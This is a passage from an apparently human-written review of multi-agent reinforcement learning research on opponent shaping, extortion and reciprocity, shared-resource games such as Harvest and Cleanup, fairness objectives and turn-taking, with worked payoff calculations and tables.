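
This is another prisoner's dilemma, since an agent always does better in a single round by being greedy, but two greedy agents do worse than two restrained ones. Agents trained independently with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, learned to ask for a lot of everything. Advantage Alignment agents started greedily and then gradually gave up the items their partner valued more. They cooperated with one another and didn't let an always-greedy agent exploit them.

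Duque and colleagues also trained PPO agents to maximise the sum of both payoffs. These agents did well with each other, but they never learned to retaliate, so ordinary PPO agents exploited them.

With more than two agents, Advantage Alignment sums the extra term over all the partners. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied this version to a simulated economy in which companies could spend part of their capital on reducing a shared climate risk. Total wealth was higher than with PPO. However, the researchers had to multiply the mitigation-effectiveness parameter by 70 to turn the simulation into a clear dilemma, and total wealth doesn't measure how evenly the companies shared the gains.

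### Why two shapers can end up cooperating

Agents trained to exploit others can cooperate with each other. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to extortion itself. An extortioner partly rewards cooperation, so another extortioner that faces it has a reason to cooperate more.

Suppose two agents use the earlier strategy, in which both begin by cooperating and never cooperate after a defection, and weight each round at $\gamma = 0.9$ of the one before. If both return 80 per cent of the other's cooperation, each has a total discounted payoff of about 3.6. If one starts returning all of it, its own payoff rises to about 4.4. If both do, each gets 10. In general, an agent gains by returning more cooperation if $\gamma$ times its partner's rate of return is above 1/2.

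A naive learner that has come to cooperate puts less pressure on a shaper. Its policy changes slowly, so it keeps cooperating for some time after the shaper starts returning less. The shaper can therefore keep most of the gains, as long as it offers enough to stop the learner from drifting back to defection.

In experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, agents that had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative when they then trained against each other. Agents also learned to cooperate when they trained in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents. In a group with only learning-aware agents, they kept defecting against each other, because none of these agents could observe how a naive learner responds to rewards and punishments.

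The same explanation accounts for a weakness of LOLA. When a LOLA agent looks a few learning steps ahead, the partner it simulates still resembles the actual one, which is also trying to shape it. When it looks many steps ahead, the simulated partner has had time to give in. Two agents that look this far ahead therefore keep trying to extort each other, and both earn little.

In a two-player game where agents had to clean a river so that apples would grow, learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more fairly with each other than agents trained by earlier methods did. When paired with a naive agent, they left more of the cleaning to it.

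### Working out who the partner is

These methods need one agent to observe another's learning over many episodes. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed that adaptation within a single episode can take the place of that learning. Their agents used a neural network that remembered all 100 rounds of an episode. Half of each agent's opponents were other learners, and the rest followed fixed random rules for responding to the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they were facing.

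The agents learned to cooperate with one another. Either removing the fixed opponents from training or telling the agents at the start whom they were facing led to mutual defection instead. In both cases, the agents no longer had to work out their opponent's strategy from its moves. An agent that doesn't adapt to its opponent's moves can't learn within the episode that cooperation will be rewarded, so the opponent has less reason to reward cooperation.

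Weis and colleagues then examined the process in stages. Agents trained only against fixed opponents learned to identify an opponent's strategy and respond to it during play. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. Two such extortioners, trained against each other, moved towards cooperation.

The extortioners' success depended on the training method. Agents trained with an actor-critic method earned about 1.25 per round against a frozen agent, more than the 1 they would have earned from mutual cooperation. Agents that planned ahead with a learned model of the game earned only about 0.9, although they still got the larger share. Some pairs of actor-critic extortioners cooperated for a time but later fell back into mutual defection.

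This result is promising for systems that already adapt to what they have seen, as language models do. But the experiments cover only the prisoner's dilemma, where both agents are in the same position and one outcome is obviously fair. They don't show how such agents would settle a disagreement over an uneven bargain.

### Shaping a language model

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi adapted the outer-game approach to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (October 2025). They trained copies of a small model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, to play repeated games by outputting a single word or letter. The naive model saw the last round and learned after every 20-round episode. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes and learned only after five episodes, so its training reflected how its partner had changed.

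The table gives the average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

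In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0. The shaper therefore got nearly the maximum possible. As with M-FOS, its partner would have done better by defecting, so the shaper exploited a slow learner rather than reaching a convention with it for dividing rewards.

Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict, in which one player wins 1 from the other if their choices match and loses 1 if they don't. The shaper learned to predict its naive partner's choices almost perfectly, although the partner could have avoided heavy losses by choosing at random.

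Inequality is more durable in Chicken. If one player goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1, and neither can gain by changing only its own move. If both go straight, each loses 5. Pairs of naive learners also settled on this unequal outcome, and their averages are equal at 2.00 only because each player got 3 about equally often by chance. The shaper influenced the outcome so that it got 3.

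In the stag hunt, two players who hunt a stag together get 4 each, the best outcome for both, but a player who tries it alone gets nothing. Naive pairs usually ended up hunting hares, which gave them 1 each. The shaper led its partner to hunt the stag, which was in both players' interest.

In the last game, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The shaper then had no reason to exploit a cooperative partner, since defecting would have earned it only 4. This shows that a shaper can teach cooperation when mutual cooperation gives it the highest payoff, which was true here only because the researchers had changed that payoff.

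To check whether the extra information alone could explain the shaper's advantage, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of outcomes in the current episode. The pair still ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. When the shaper and its partner saw the payoffs as a table, the shaper's average payoff fell to 3.50 and its partner's rose to 0.53. The shaper faced a naive learner in all these games, so it remains unclear whether two language-model shapers would reciprocate.

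### Which kind of reciprocity lasts?

Cooperation between two copies of the same learner may not last with a different partner. The PPO agents that maximised the sum of payoffs cooperated only while both had the same goal. A tit-for-tat player is safer because its policy includes retaliation. In Garrido-Merchán's calculation, if two such players are patient enough, neither has a reason to defect, even if one starts looking for a better reply.

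LOLA resists some attempts to exploit it but not others. Foerster and colleagues tested it against an agent that anticipated a LOLA update instead of a naive one. That agent earned 0.83 and the LOLA agent 0.86, so the extra foresight didn't help. But when Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, which searches more widely than gradient methods, it earned 1.27 against LOLA and left LOLA with −0.09. With PPO, M-FOS didn't find this strategy, and both agents earned almost 1. A learner can therefore appear safe from exploitation only because its opponents haven't searched enough to find a strategy that exploits it.

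Two LOLA agents can also both do badly when they play each other. In Lu and colleagues' version of chicken, each player loses 100 in a crash. A pair of LOLA agents lost about 86 each on average, as each went straight to make the other swerve. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes it can shape a naive partner without adapting to that partner's attempts to shape it.

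Agents can keep reciprocating and still divide resources unfairly. The bargaining game of Duque and colleagues gives the two agents mirror-image interests, so exchanging concessions naturally leads to equal payoffs. Where interests are not mirrored, patient agents could sustain many unequal exchanges with the same threats. Duque and colleagues proved that the extra term in Advantage Alignment vanishes at a Nash equilibrium. The term can affect which equilibrium agents reach, but once they have settled on an unequal one, or on mutual defection, it does not move them away from it.

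## Who gets what when agents share a resource that can run out?

When two agents fail to agree on how to split 10 coins, they lose one round. In a common-pool game, the damage can last, because what the agents take now determines how much they will have to divide later. They must keep the resource from running out as well as settle who harvests how much. Learning agents sometimes preserve the resource only by dividing the harvest very unequally.

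### Harvest and Cleanup

Most research on this question uses two video games. One is the apple game of Perolat and colleagues, now usually called Harvest. Each agent sees only the part of the map around it and can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam. An apple is worth 1 point. In the original version, the chance that an empty spot grows a new apple at each step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The chance is zero with no apples nearby, 1 per cent with one or two, 5 per cent with three or four, and 10 per cent with more.

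The table shows how many apples a patch of five spots, all within range of each other, produces if agents always leave the same number unpicked.

| Apples left standing | New apples per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 |

An agent with the patch to itself does best by leaving three apples. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Perolat and colleagues used, the future harvest from those three is worth $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$ points, more than the 3 points the agent would get by taking them now. But if twelve agents share the harvest equally, each can expect only 0.83 points from it. Any of them would then do better by taking the last three apples, even if the other eleven were willing to wait.

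In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a separate river is clean enough. Waste keeps building up in the river, and agents must leave the field to remove it. They get no direct reward for cleaning. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) start each episode with slightly too much waste for any apples to grow, so agents must clean the river before there is anything to eat.

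Agents face different temptations in the two games. In *SocialJax*, a software suite of such games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed agents trained for the group's total reward with agents trained for their own. In an open version of Harvest, a single selfish agent severely reduced what the others earned, because it took the last apple from patch after patch. An agent did best by holding back if all the others did, but not once some of them had stopped holding back. In Cleanup, at least three agents had to clean before apples would grow, but once enough were cleaning, the others did better by picking apples. This favours a division of labour in which some agents clean while others eat.

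### Depletion and recovery

Perolat and colleagues trained independent Q-learners to collect apples for themselves. On an open map, the group went through three phases.

For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered and picked whatever apples they came across. They harvested so poorly that apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency, the group's total reward, was close to its peak. They also learned not to fire the beam, because it brought them no benefit, so the measure of peace rose.

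Then the agents became so good at finding apples that the stock no longer had time to recover. Sustainability, the average time at which agents collect their rewards, fell sharply. At the worst point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random, and no apples were left about halfway through each episode.

From about episode 1,500, the agents began to learn that removing a rival left more apples for themselves. At first they fired at each other when apples were scarce, but later they did so even when apples were plentiful. Peace declined, but efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original levels. Hits took agents out of play, so fewer were harvesting at any one time. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents used the resource much less sustainably.

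The agents thus saved the apples without learning to hold back for one another's sake, and they didn't find the best outcome available to them. Late in a similar experiment, agents that fired the beam earned more than agents that didn't, however many of the others fired it. The equilibrium was therefore for all twelve to fire, although average earnings would have been highest if seven had refrained.

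### Why exclusion makes shares unequal

Agents can remove each other from play and still end up with equal shares if everyone spends some time out. Inequality arises when the same agents keep others out of the same place. To study this, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents fire the beam that removes others. That agent took over a small territory, drove the others away and harvested sustainably inside it. The others shared the rest of the map, stripped it and collected less.

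In my example of the five-spot patch, owning the territory raises an agent's share of the future harvest from 0.83 points to 10. The owner then has a selfish reason to preserve the patch, as did the single agent that learned to harvest sustainably when playing alone. Excluding others saves the apples because it gives one agent the benefit of saving them, and this also makes the division unequal.

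This agent may have won only because it alone had the beam, so Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to all twelve agents and varied the map instead. They put walls around four regions, with either one entrance each or several, and compared these maps with one that had no interior walls. Inequality was greater when regions had only one entrance, because agents could defend them more easily. The first agent to learn to defend one took much of the reward for a long time.

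This advantage lasted when apples grew closer together in one region, and so grew back faster there, but the other agents eventually caught up if all the regions were equally productive. Learning first brought no such advantage on maps with several entrances or no walls. As in Freeborn's bargaining model, early luck could decide who got the larger share, but here only if the map made it possible to defend that share.

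### Envy and guilt

Agents that dislike inequality might share a resource more peacefully than selfish agents, which can save it by fighting over it. Hughes and colleagues gave groups of five actor-critic agents a form of inequity aversion similar to what de Jong and colleagues used in bargaining. The bargaining formula compares payoffs at the end of a game. In Harvest, agents eat at different moments, so comparing their rewards at each step would make whoever had just eaten look rich.

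To avoid this, the researchers compared running totals that fade over time. If agent $i$ earns $r_i^t$ at step $t$, its smoothed reward is

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ sets how quickly old rewards fade. The agent then learns from

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{a}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t,\,0) - \frac{b}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t,\,0).$$

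As in the bargaining formula, the $a$ term penalises an agent for being behind and the $b$ term for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare these to envy and guilt, which are convenient names for what are only terms in a reward. Of the values they tried, $a = 5$ and $b = 0.05$ gave the strongest results.

Suppose one agent has a smoothed reward of 10 and the other four have 2 each. If the leader has the guilt term, it loses $0.05 \times 8 = 0.4$ points per step until its lead fades. If one of the others has the envy term, it loses $\tfrac{5}{4} \times 8 = 10$ points per step. In these versions of the games, the beam imposes a fine that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. Fining the leader cuts the envious agent's penalty from 10 to 3.75, with the remainder due to now being 1 point behind each of the other three, so it has a strong reason to punish anyone who gets far ahead.

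Each term helped mainly in one game. Guilt worked well in Cleanup because an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which grows apples for the others. In groups where all five agents had the guilt term, two consistently removed a lot of waste. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, because a fine can make eating less attractive but doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

Envy worked better in Harvest. An agent that picks too fast gets ahead of the rest, so envious agents fine it while it is doing the damage. One envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, whereas guilt in all five brought only a small improvement. The agents ate many more apples than before but lost a large part of the gain to fines, each of which destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples.

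Much of the benefit of penalizing inequality seems to come from timing. Agents have trouble connecting overharvesting with the harm it causes because the harm appears much later, whereas inequality appears immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the improvement disappeared.

A simplified calculation, based on one of theirs, shows why guilt needs company. In a large group, let cooperators earn $c$ in the short run and defectors a higher amount $d$, and let a fraction $q$ of agents cooperate. A defector is then ahead of the average by $q(d-c)$. If guilt costs it $g$ times this lead, it ends up with

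$$d - g\,q\,(d-c),$$

which is less than $c$ only if $q > 1/g$. With $g = 2$, at least half the group must already be cooperating. A guilty agent surrounded by defectors is not ahead of anyone and has nothing to feel guilty about. This also makes guilty agents easy to exploit, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge.

Neither the envy term nor the guilt term is a concern for fair shares in the ordinary sense. In a simple two-player game, agents with the envy term pressed a button that removed a better-off player's apples, although they gained none themselves. The guilt term can leave the work unevenly divided, as it did in the groups where two agents did much of the cleaning. One remedy would be for agents to take turns cleaning the river.

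### Learning to enforce a rule

Agents that fine others for private reasons are not yet enforcing a rule. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studies how agents learn to punish forbidden behaviour. The agents collect 24 types of berry, each worth 4 points. One type is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, the value of every later berry drops to 1 point. By then, the agent has eaten so many other berries that it can hardly tell which one caused the drop.

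In some groups, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. When an agent ate one, the others saw it change colour, but it couldn't see the change itself. An agent that punished another lost 20 points, and the target lost 35. If the target had broken a taboo, the punisher also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when there was a taboo against eating it. They first became better at punishing offenders, and then began to avoid the berry. This order makes sense, since agents face no penalty for breaking a rule that nobody enforces.

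Köster and colleagues then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. Groups with both taboos learned to avoid the poison better than groups with only the useful one. In the middle of training they also earned more in total, even though every punishment lowers the group's total, by 20 points if it is correct and 55 if it is mistaken. The second taboo gave agents more offenders to practise punishing. Some groups with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, while the groups with both did not. By the end of training, the second taboo no longer raised total earnings.

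This is good evidence that agents can learn to enforce a rule, but weaker evidence about how they would share a scarce resource. The berries grew back quickly, so the agents had little reason to compete. The researchers also supplied the hardest parts of a norm by deciding what was forbidden, marking the offenders and rewarding the enforcers. Harvest has no such reward for firing the beam, so an agent has to gain from the apples its rival leaves behind or from reduced envy.

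The agents got the same reward for enforcing the harmless taboo as for enforcing the useful one, so they had no reason to prefer the useful one. They could presumably learn in the same way to punish anyone from one group who picked berries in the best part of the map. Learned enforcement can therefore maintain either a fair or an unfair division, depending on the rule.

Agents could also learn from one another what to punish. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) mentions an approach in which agents learn to disapprove of actions in contexts where others are likely to disapprove too. Such agreement would make a norm more stable, but not fairer.

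### Sharing the rewards

A designer can also avoid punishment by rewarding each agent for what the others harvest. Guo and colleagues had agents exchange part of their rewards. With a weight of 0.5, for example, an agent gets half as much reward when another agent eats an apple as when it eats one itself. The table shows average returns in the open version of Harvest and in Cleanup.

| Weight on another agent's reward | Harvest | Cleanup |
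|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 67 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 1,260 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 1,780 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 1,310 |
| 1 (fully shared) | 420 | 970 |

Selfish agents earned nothing in Cleanup, but agents that shared even a little of their reward earned something. In Harvest, a little sharing achieved almost nothing, and the agents did best when they shared everything. In Cleanup, however, returns were lower with full sharing than with a weight of 0.5. When every agent receives the same reward, it is hard for each to learn which of its own actions contributed, and an agent that does nothing receives as much as one that works. Guo and colleagues suggest that this explains the lower returns.

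They also tested a reward that aims at a particular balance between an agent's own earnings and everyone else's. It uses the angle

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{average reward of the others}}{\text{own reward}}\right)$$

and penalises the agent for straying from a target. A target of 0° is selfish, 90° is fully altruistic, and 45° means earning the same as the others on average.

The equal target did badly. In Harvest, it led to a return of 68, compared with 80 for the selfish target and 255 for the altruistic one. In Cleanup, the returns were 51 for the equal target and 1,411 for the altruistic one. Agents can meet the equal target by all earning very little, so it gives them no reason to grow more apples. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the equal target, because Guo and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by testing it at 90° and then kept it fixed.

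However, a group that maximises the sum of its rewards has no reason to care whether seven agents eat or only two.

### Fairness as the goal

To make the distribution matter, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replaced the sum of the agents' rewards with the sum of their logarithms. If $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected long-run reward, the agents together maximise

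$$\sum_i \log V_i.$$

This is the same as maximising the product of the rewards, which is Nash's bargaining solution when each agent gets zero if they fail to agree. In training, this divides each agent's advantage by the reward it already expects, so an extra apple for an agent that expects 4 counts four times as much as one for an agent that expects 16.

The researchers trained seven agents on Cleanup in both ways. Agents that maximised the plain sum collected about 40 apples per episode. Only two learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient was close to 0.8, near the maximum for seven agents. Agents that maximised the sum of logarithms collected about 120 apples and shared them fairly evenly, so fairness appeared to triple the harvest.

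I doubt that this result holds generally. Xu and colleagues used episodes of only 100 steps and only 300,000 training steps, which may have left the agents that maximised the sum stuck at an early stage. Guo and colleagues found that fully shared rewards worked reasonably well in Cleanup. Xu and colleagues also note that seven agents were too few to make apples really scarce, so their experiment is weak evidence of how agents would divide a resource when there isn't enough for everyone.

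A follow-up from June 2026 compared fair training with stronger methods for maximising the sum. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a family of goals called α-fairness (this $\alpha$ is not the learning rate):

$$U_\alpha(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}, \qquad\text{or}\quad \log x \ \text{ if } \alpha = 1.$$

At $\alpha = 0$, only the total matters. At $\alpha = 1$, the goal is again the Nash product, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the worst-off agent counts, as in the egalitarian solution. A designer can therefore adjust $\alpha$ to move gradually between the standards that bargaining theorists have debated.

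In both Harvest and Cleanup, the fair agents divided the apples more evenly than agents trained by the same methods to maximise the total. They also collected slightly more apples in Harvest, but their advantage in Cleanup was minimal. The threefold gain in the first paper therefore looks more like a failure of the training it used for comparison than a general benefit of fairness. The fairer distribution is better supported, since it appeared in both papers and both games.

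Higher values of $\alpha$ mostly brought more equality, but training became unstable above 1, probably because the formula gives so much weight to the agents that expect the least reward. The researchers add 0.1 to each expected reward to keep the weights finite. An agent expecting 0.1 counts about 80 times as much as one expecting 16 at $\alpha = 1$, and over 700 times as much at $\alpha = 1.5$. The whole group's training then depends on what the worst learner happens to do next. In Cleanup, one method needed a limit on each policy change ten times tighter at $\alpha = 1.5$ than at lower values.

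Other results also depend on the exact settings. In the first paper, the agents did best when they gave the others' log rewards a weight of 0.7 under one training method, but 0.5 under another. In the reward-sharing experiments of Guo and colleagues, the return of 1,310 in Cleanup had a standard deviation of 410 between training runs. This variation makes the ranking of neighbouring settings uncertain, but it can't account for the difference between 0 and more than 1,000. The evidence that selfish agents fail in Cleanup and that some concern for others helps is much stronger than the evidence for any particular amount of concern being best.

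### Equal apples or equal rewards?

All the agents so far valued apples equally. Demir and colleagues changed this in a game of Harvest with ten agents. Five earned 0.5 points per apple and the other five earned 1.5. If both kinds pick the same number of apples, they earn different points, so they count as unequal under a reward that penalises inequality.

This had perverse effects. The envy and guilt terms of Hughes and colleagues penalized the low-reward agents so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, leaving the apples to the others. With a 45° target, the low-reward agents aimed the beam at the high-reward agents because this narrowed the gap.

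What would be a fair division here? Imagine two agents, one of each kind, that can harvest 40 apples without damaging the stock.

| Goal | Apples for the low-reward agent | Apples for the high-reward agent | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 | 40 | 0 and 60 |
| Equal rewards | 30 | 10 | 15 and 15 |
| Largest product | 20 | 20 | 10 and 30 |

Maximizing the product of the agents' rewards gives them equal numbers of apples because, as in Nash's bargaining problem, changing the scale of either agent's reward doesn't change which division is best. An equal split is harder to defend if an apple really does feed one agent three times as well as the other.

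Demir and colleagues took a different route to a similar result. They took the lowest value $L_i$ and the highest value $H_i$ that each agent's smoothed reward had reached so far, and compared agents by how far along this range they currently stood:

$$\frac{e_i^t - L_i}{H_i - L_i}.$$

They also let designers give a stronger social incentive to agents with more influence over the game. They had agents learn about distant agents through nearby ones instead of seeing everyone's rewards. With these changes, low-reward agents no longer stood still or singled out high-reward agents, and both kinds cooperated more.

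One weakness of the scale is that it treats the best an agent has done as the best it could do. An agent that a rival has kept out of the good patches may never have had a smoothed reward above 1. At 0.8 it would appear to be doing very well, and no worse than the rival that excluded it, which gets 8 out of a possible 10. So although the method avoids mistaking natural differences for unfairness, it could miss this kind of unfairness.

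### Would the equality last?

Selfish agents can end up with equal shares for different reasons. They may all have nothing, like the agents in Cleanup that never learned to clean. Or they may be competing on open ground where none can keep the others out, as on Perolat's maps without walls. Xu and colleagues similarly argue in their February paper that selfishness can produce equality simply because all the agents are chasing the same rewards, possibly at the group's expense. The agents haven't learned to share in either case, and a wall with one entrance may be enough to end the equality.

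Equality that a designer writes into the reward depends on that reward, though it doesn't depend on the map in this way. In their June paper, Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method approaches a Nash equilibrium, but of a game in which every agent is rewarded for the same fair outcome. If one of the cleaners in Cleanup began to learn from its own apples alone, it would soon learn to eat more by leaving the others to clean the river. Agents that have stopped learning would keep sharing, but only because they no longer respond to their payoffs.

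Some of the unfair outcomes therefore fit the definition of a division convention better than the equal ones do. An agent that defends a rich patch gains by staying there, and its rivals may do better elsewhere than by walking into the beam. Agents in these games mostly have no such incentive to keep to an equal division, except where they can punish whoever takes too much and have a reason of their own to do it.

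## Do agents learn to take turns when the prize cannot be divided?

Two fishing crews can split a catch, but they can't both use the bay's only mooring on the same night, so the closest they can get to an equal split is to take turns. Game theorists study this problem with the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different places.

*Learning Strategies* (Hanaki, Sethi and colleagues, 2002) uses a version in which each player either insists on its own favourite place or yields to the other's. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 18 and the other gets 6. If both insist or both yield, they end up in different places and get 3 each. The table shows what players earn per round under some patterns of play.

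| Pattern | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player always gets its way | 18 | 6 |
| They take turns | 12 | 12 |
| Each tosses a coin | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Each insists at random five times in six | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The last row is the only equilibrium of a single round that treats the players alike, but each player gets less than a player who always gives in to the other. Taking turns is fair and wastes nothing, since the players get 24 between them each round, the most possible. It is also stable because a player that breaks the pattern for one round gets 3 instead of 18 or 6. Taking turns therefore doesn't depend on punishment, as cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma does. One player always getting its way is stable for the same reason, so both patterns are division conventions.

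### Why a learner must remember the last round

An agent with no memory can only insist with some fixed probability. Two such agents earn equal amounts only if their probabilities are the same, and then each can get at most 7.5. To reach 12, an agent has to behave differently after getting its way than after yielding, so it must know what happened last time.

This rules out some of the best-known learning rules. In fictitious play, an agent counts how often its partner has chosen each action and picks the best response to those frequencies. With these payoffs, insisting is better if the partner yields in more than one round in six. A partner that takes turns yields in half the rounds, so a fictitious player would always insist instead of taking turns. Roth-Erev learning has a similar limitation, because it keeps a single weight for each action, regardless of what happened in the previous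 round.

People are much better than these learning agents at taking turns. Hanaki and colleagues discuss an experiment by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey in which 24 pairs played for 50 rounds. In most pairs, each player's average payoff was close to 12, which was possible only if they alternated. In simulations of the same experiment, fictitious play settled on one player's favourite equilibrium, while the outcomes of reinforcement learning were scattered between the equilibria.

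Hanaki and colleagues got agents to take turns by having them learn which rule to follow instead of which action to take. The agents chose among 26 simple rules, including tit-for-tat. An agent kept a rule for several rounds and then judged it by its average payoff. Before the simulated experiment, 1,000 agents practised for a long time with changing partners.

In the Battle of the Sexes, four rules came to dominate. Two of them swap actions every round regardless of what the partner does, so two agents using the same one clash every round. The two most popular rules avoid this. One yields once and then insists until the partner yields, and the other insists once and then yields until the partner insists. When an agent using the second of these meets one that swaps every round, they are taking turns by the third round, even if both start by insisting.

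Hanaki and colleagues call the human pattern "virtually impossible to replicate with action-learning models". This is true of learners that value each action the same way regardless of what happened before, but a Q-learner whose state includes the last outcome can represent turn-taking. The match with people is also only rough, and the researchers chose the settings that worked best across the four games they studied.

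### When yielding costs something

Taking turns is harder when the player who yields would do better not to. In *How individuals learn to take turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between a freeway and a side road. If both took the freeway, each got 0 points. If they split up, the one on the freeway got 300 and the other lost 100. If both took the side road, each lost 200. The freeway is the better choice whatever the other player does, but players who alternate average 100 points each per round.

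Of 24 pairs that played for at least 300 rounds, 17 eventually settled into lasting alternation. Most discovered it by chance, when both players happened to switch roads at the same time. If player $l$ switches roads in a fraction $r_l$ of rounds, the expected wait for a suitable switch among $N$ players is

$$T = 2^N\,\frac{\big((N/2)!\big)^2}{N!}\,\prod_{l=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_l}.$$

If everyone switches in 20 per cent of rounds, this gives 50 rounds for two players but nearly 1,700 for four. Groups of four did find alternation harder, except those made up of two pairs that had already learned it, which coordinated quickly every time.

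The instructions told players that everyone could average 100 points by varying their decisions. This hint raised the rate of switching by 75 per cent compared with control experiments.

### Patience and loss aversion

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2019), in *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners*, studied Q-learners in the Battle of the Exes, a game closely related to the Battle of the Sexes. Two agents choose between a large reward and a small one, and if they choose the same one, both get nothing. Each agent remembers only the previous outcome. Pairs always learned to take turns if the discount factor was above 0.995, the learning rate was below 0.5 and they played more than 100,000 rounds, whereas people need about 25 rounds.

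Patience probably helps for the same reason as in the repeated ultimatum game, where it was worthwhile for a patient responder to refuse low offers until the proposer gave way. With the payoffs of Hanaki and colleagues, an agent that always yields gets 6 per round. If it starts insisting, it gets 3 until its partner gives way and about 12 afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.9, insisting is worthwhile if the clashes last no more than 10 rounds. The favoured agent gets 12 if it accepts taking turns and 18 if its partner goes back to yielding, so holding out is worth it for only 4 rounds. At 0.995, the limits rise to 219 and 101 rounds, which gives slow learners much more time to discover a better pattern.

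Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla sped up learning by giving the agents a form of the envy term from the models of inequity aversion, which they call loss aversion. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the two agents' total rewards over the last two rounds, agent $i$ learns from

$$u_i = r_i - a\,\max(0,\;R_j - R_i).$$

With $a = 0.5$ and payoffs of 18 and 6, an agent that always yields earns 12 over two rounds while its partner earns 36, so the penalty lowers its reward from 6 to $-6$. Constant clashes give it 3, so it no longer has a reason to yield. If the agents take turns, both earn 24 over two rounds and neither is penalised. The two-round total matters because comparing only the latest round would penalise whichever agent had just yielded.

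With this term, the larger reward became evenly distributed much sooner, in runs of 10,000 rounds and with a discount factor of only 0.9. The term also helped when agents could change direction on the way to a reward. Without it, they learned to keep changing direction so that the round never ended. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla point out that people, by contrast, take turns more often when they can see each other move.

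However, their fairness score is a poor test of turn-taking. It compares how often each agent got the larger reward and counts a pair as perfectly fair if neither agent ever got it. Some loss-averse pairs may have clashed forever and still received the top score.

### Measuring turns instead of totals

Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, use two sequences of winners, ABABABAB and ABBAABBA, to show why total wins cannot measure turn-taking. Each agent wins four times in both, so any measure based on totals gives the two sequences the same score, even though the agents alternate strictly only in the first.

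The researchers define perfect alternation among $n$ agents as a pattern in which each agent wins alone exactly once in every $n$ consecutive rounds. Their main measure, CALT, gives each such window a score of

$$\left(\frac{f}{\tau}\right)^2 \times \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}(n - Y_\ell)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Here $f$ is the number of different agents that reached the prize during the window, $\tau$ is the total number of arrivals, and $Y_\ell$ is the number of agents that arrived in round $\ell$. The first factor falls when the same agents keep returning, and the second falls when several arrive together. CALT is the average over all overlapping windows. In ABBAABBA, four of the seven windows contain both agents and score 1 each. The other three contain one agent twice and score 0.25 each, so the average is 0.68.

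Papadopoulos and colleagues also propose a faster measure, Rotational Periodicity, which averages a score for how often each agent wins with a score for its average wait between wins. It gives the clumped sequence a score as low as 0.89 mostly because the sequence is so short. If the ABBA pattern continues for 1,000 rounds, the score rises to 0.999. An agent that wins $k$ of $\nu$ rounds waits for $\nu - k$ rounds in total, whatever the order, so over a long run its average wait depends almost entirely on how often it wins. The faster measure ranked the researchers' experiments in nearly the same order as CALT, but it can't replace CALT for telling whether agents with equal totals are taking turns.

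### Learners that do worse than chance

The experiments use the Honey-Jar Game, in which two to ten agents race for a jar. At each step, an agent moves forward or waits. An agent that arrives first and alone gets 100 points. If several agents tie for first, each gets 100 divided by the total number of agents, but if all the agents arrive at the same time, they get nothing. Unlike in the Battle of the Sexes, an agent that yields gets nothing that round.

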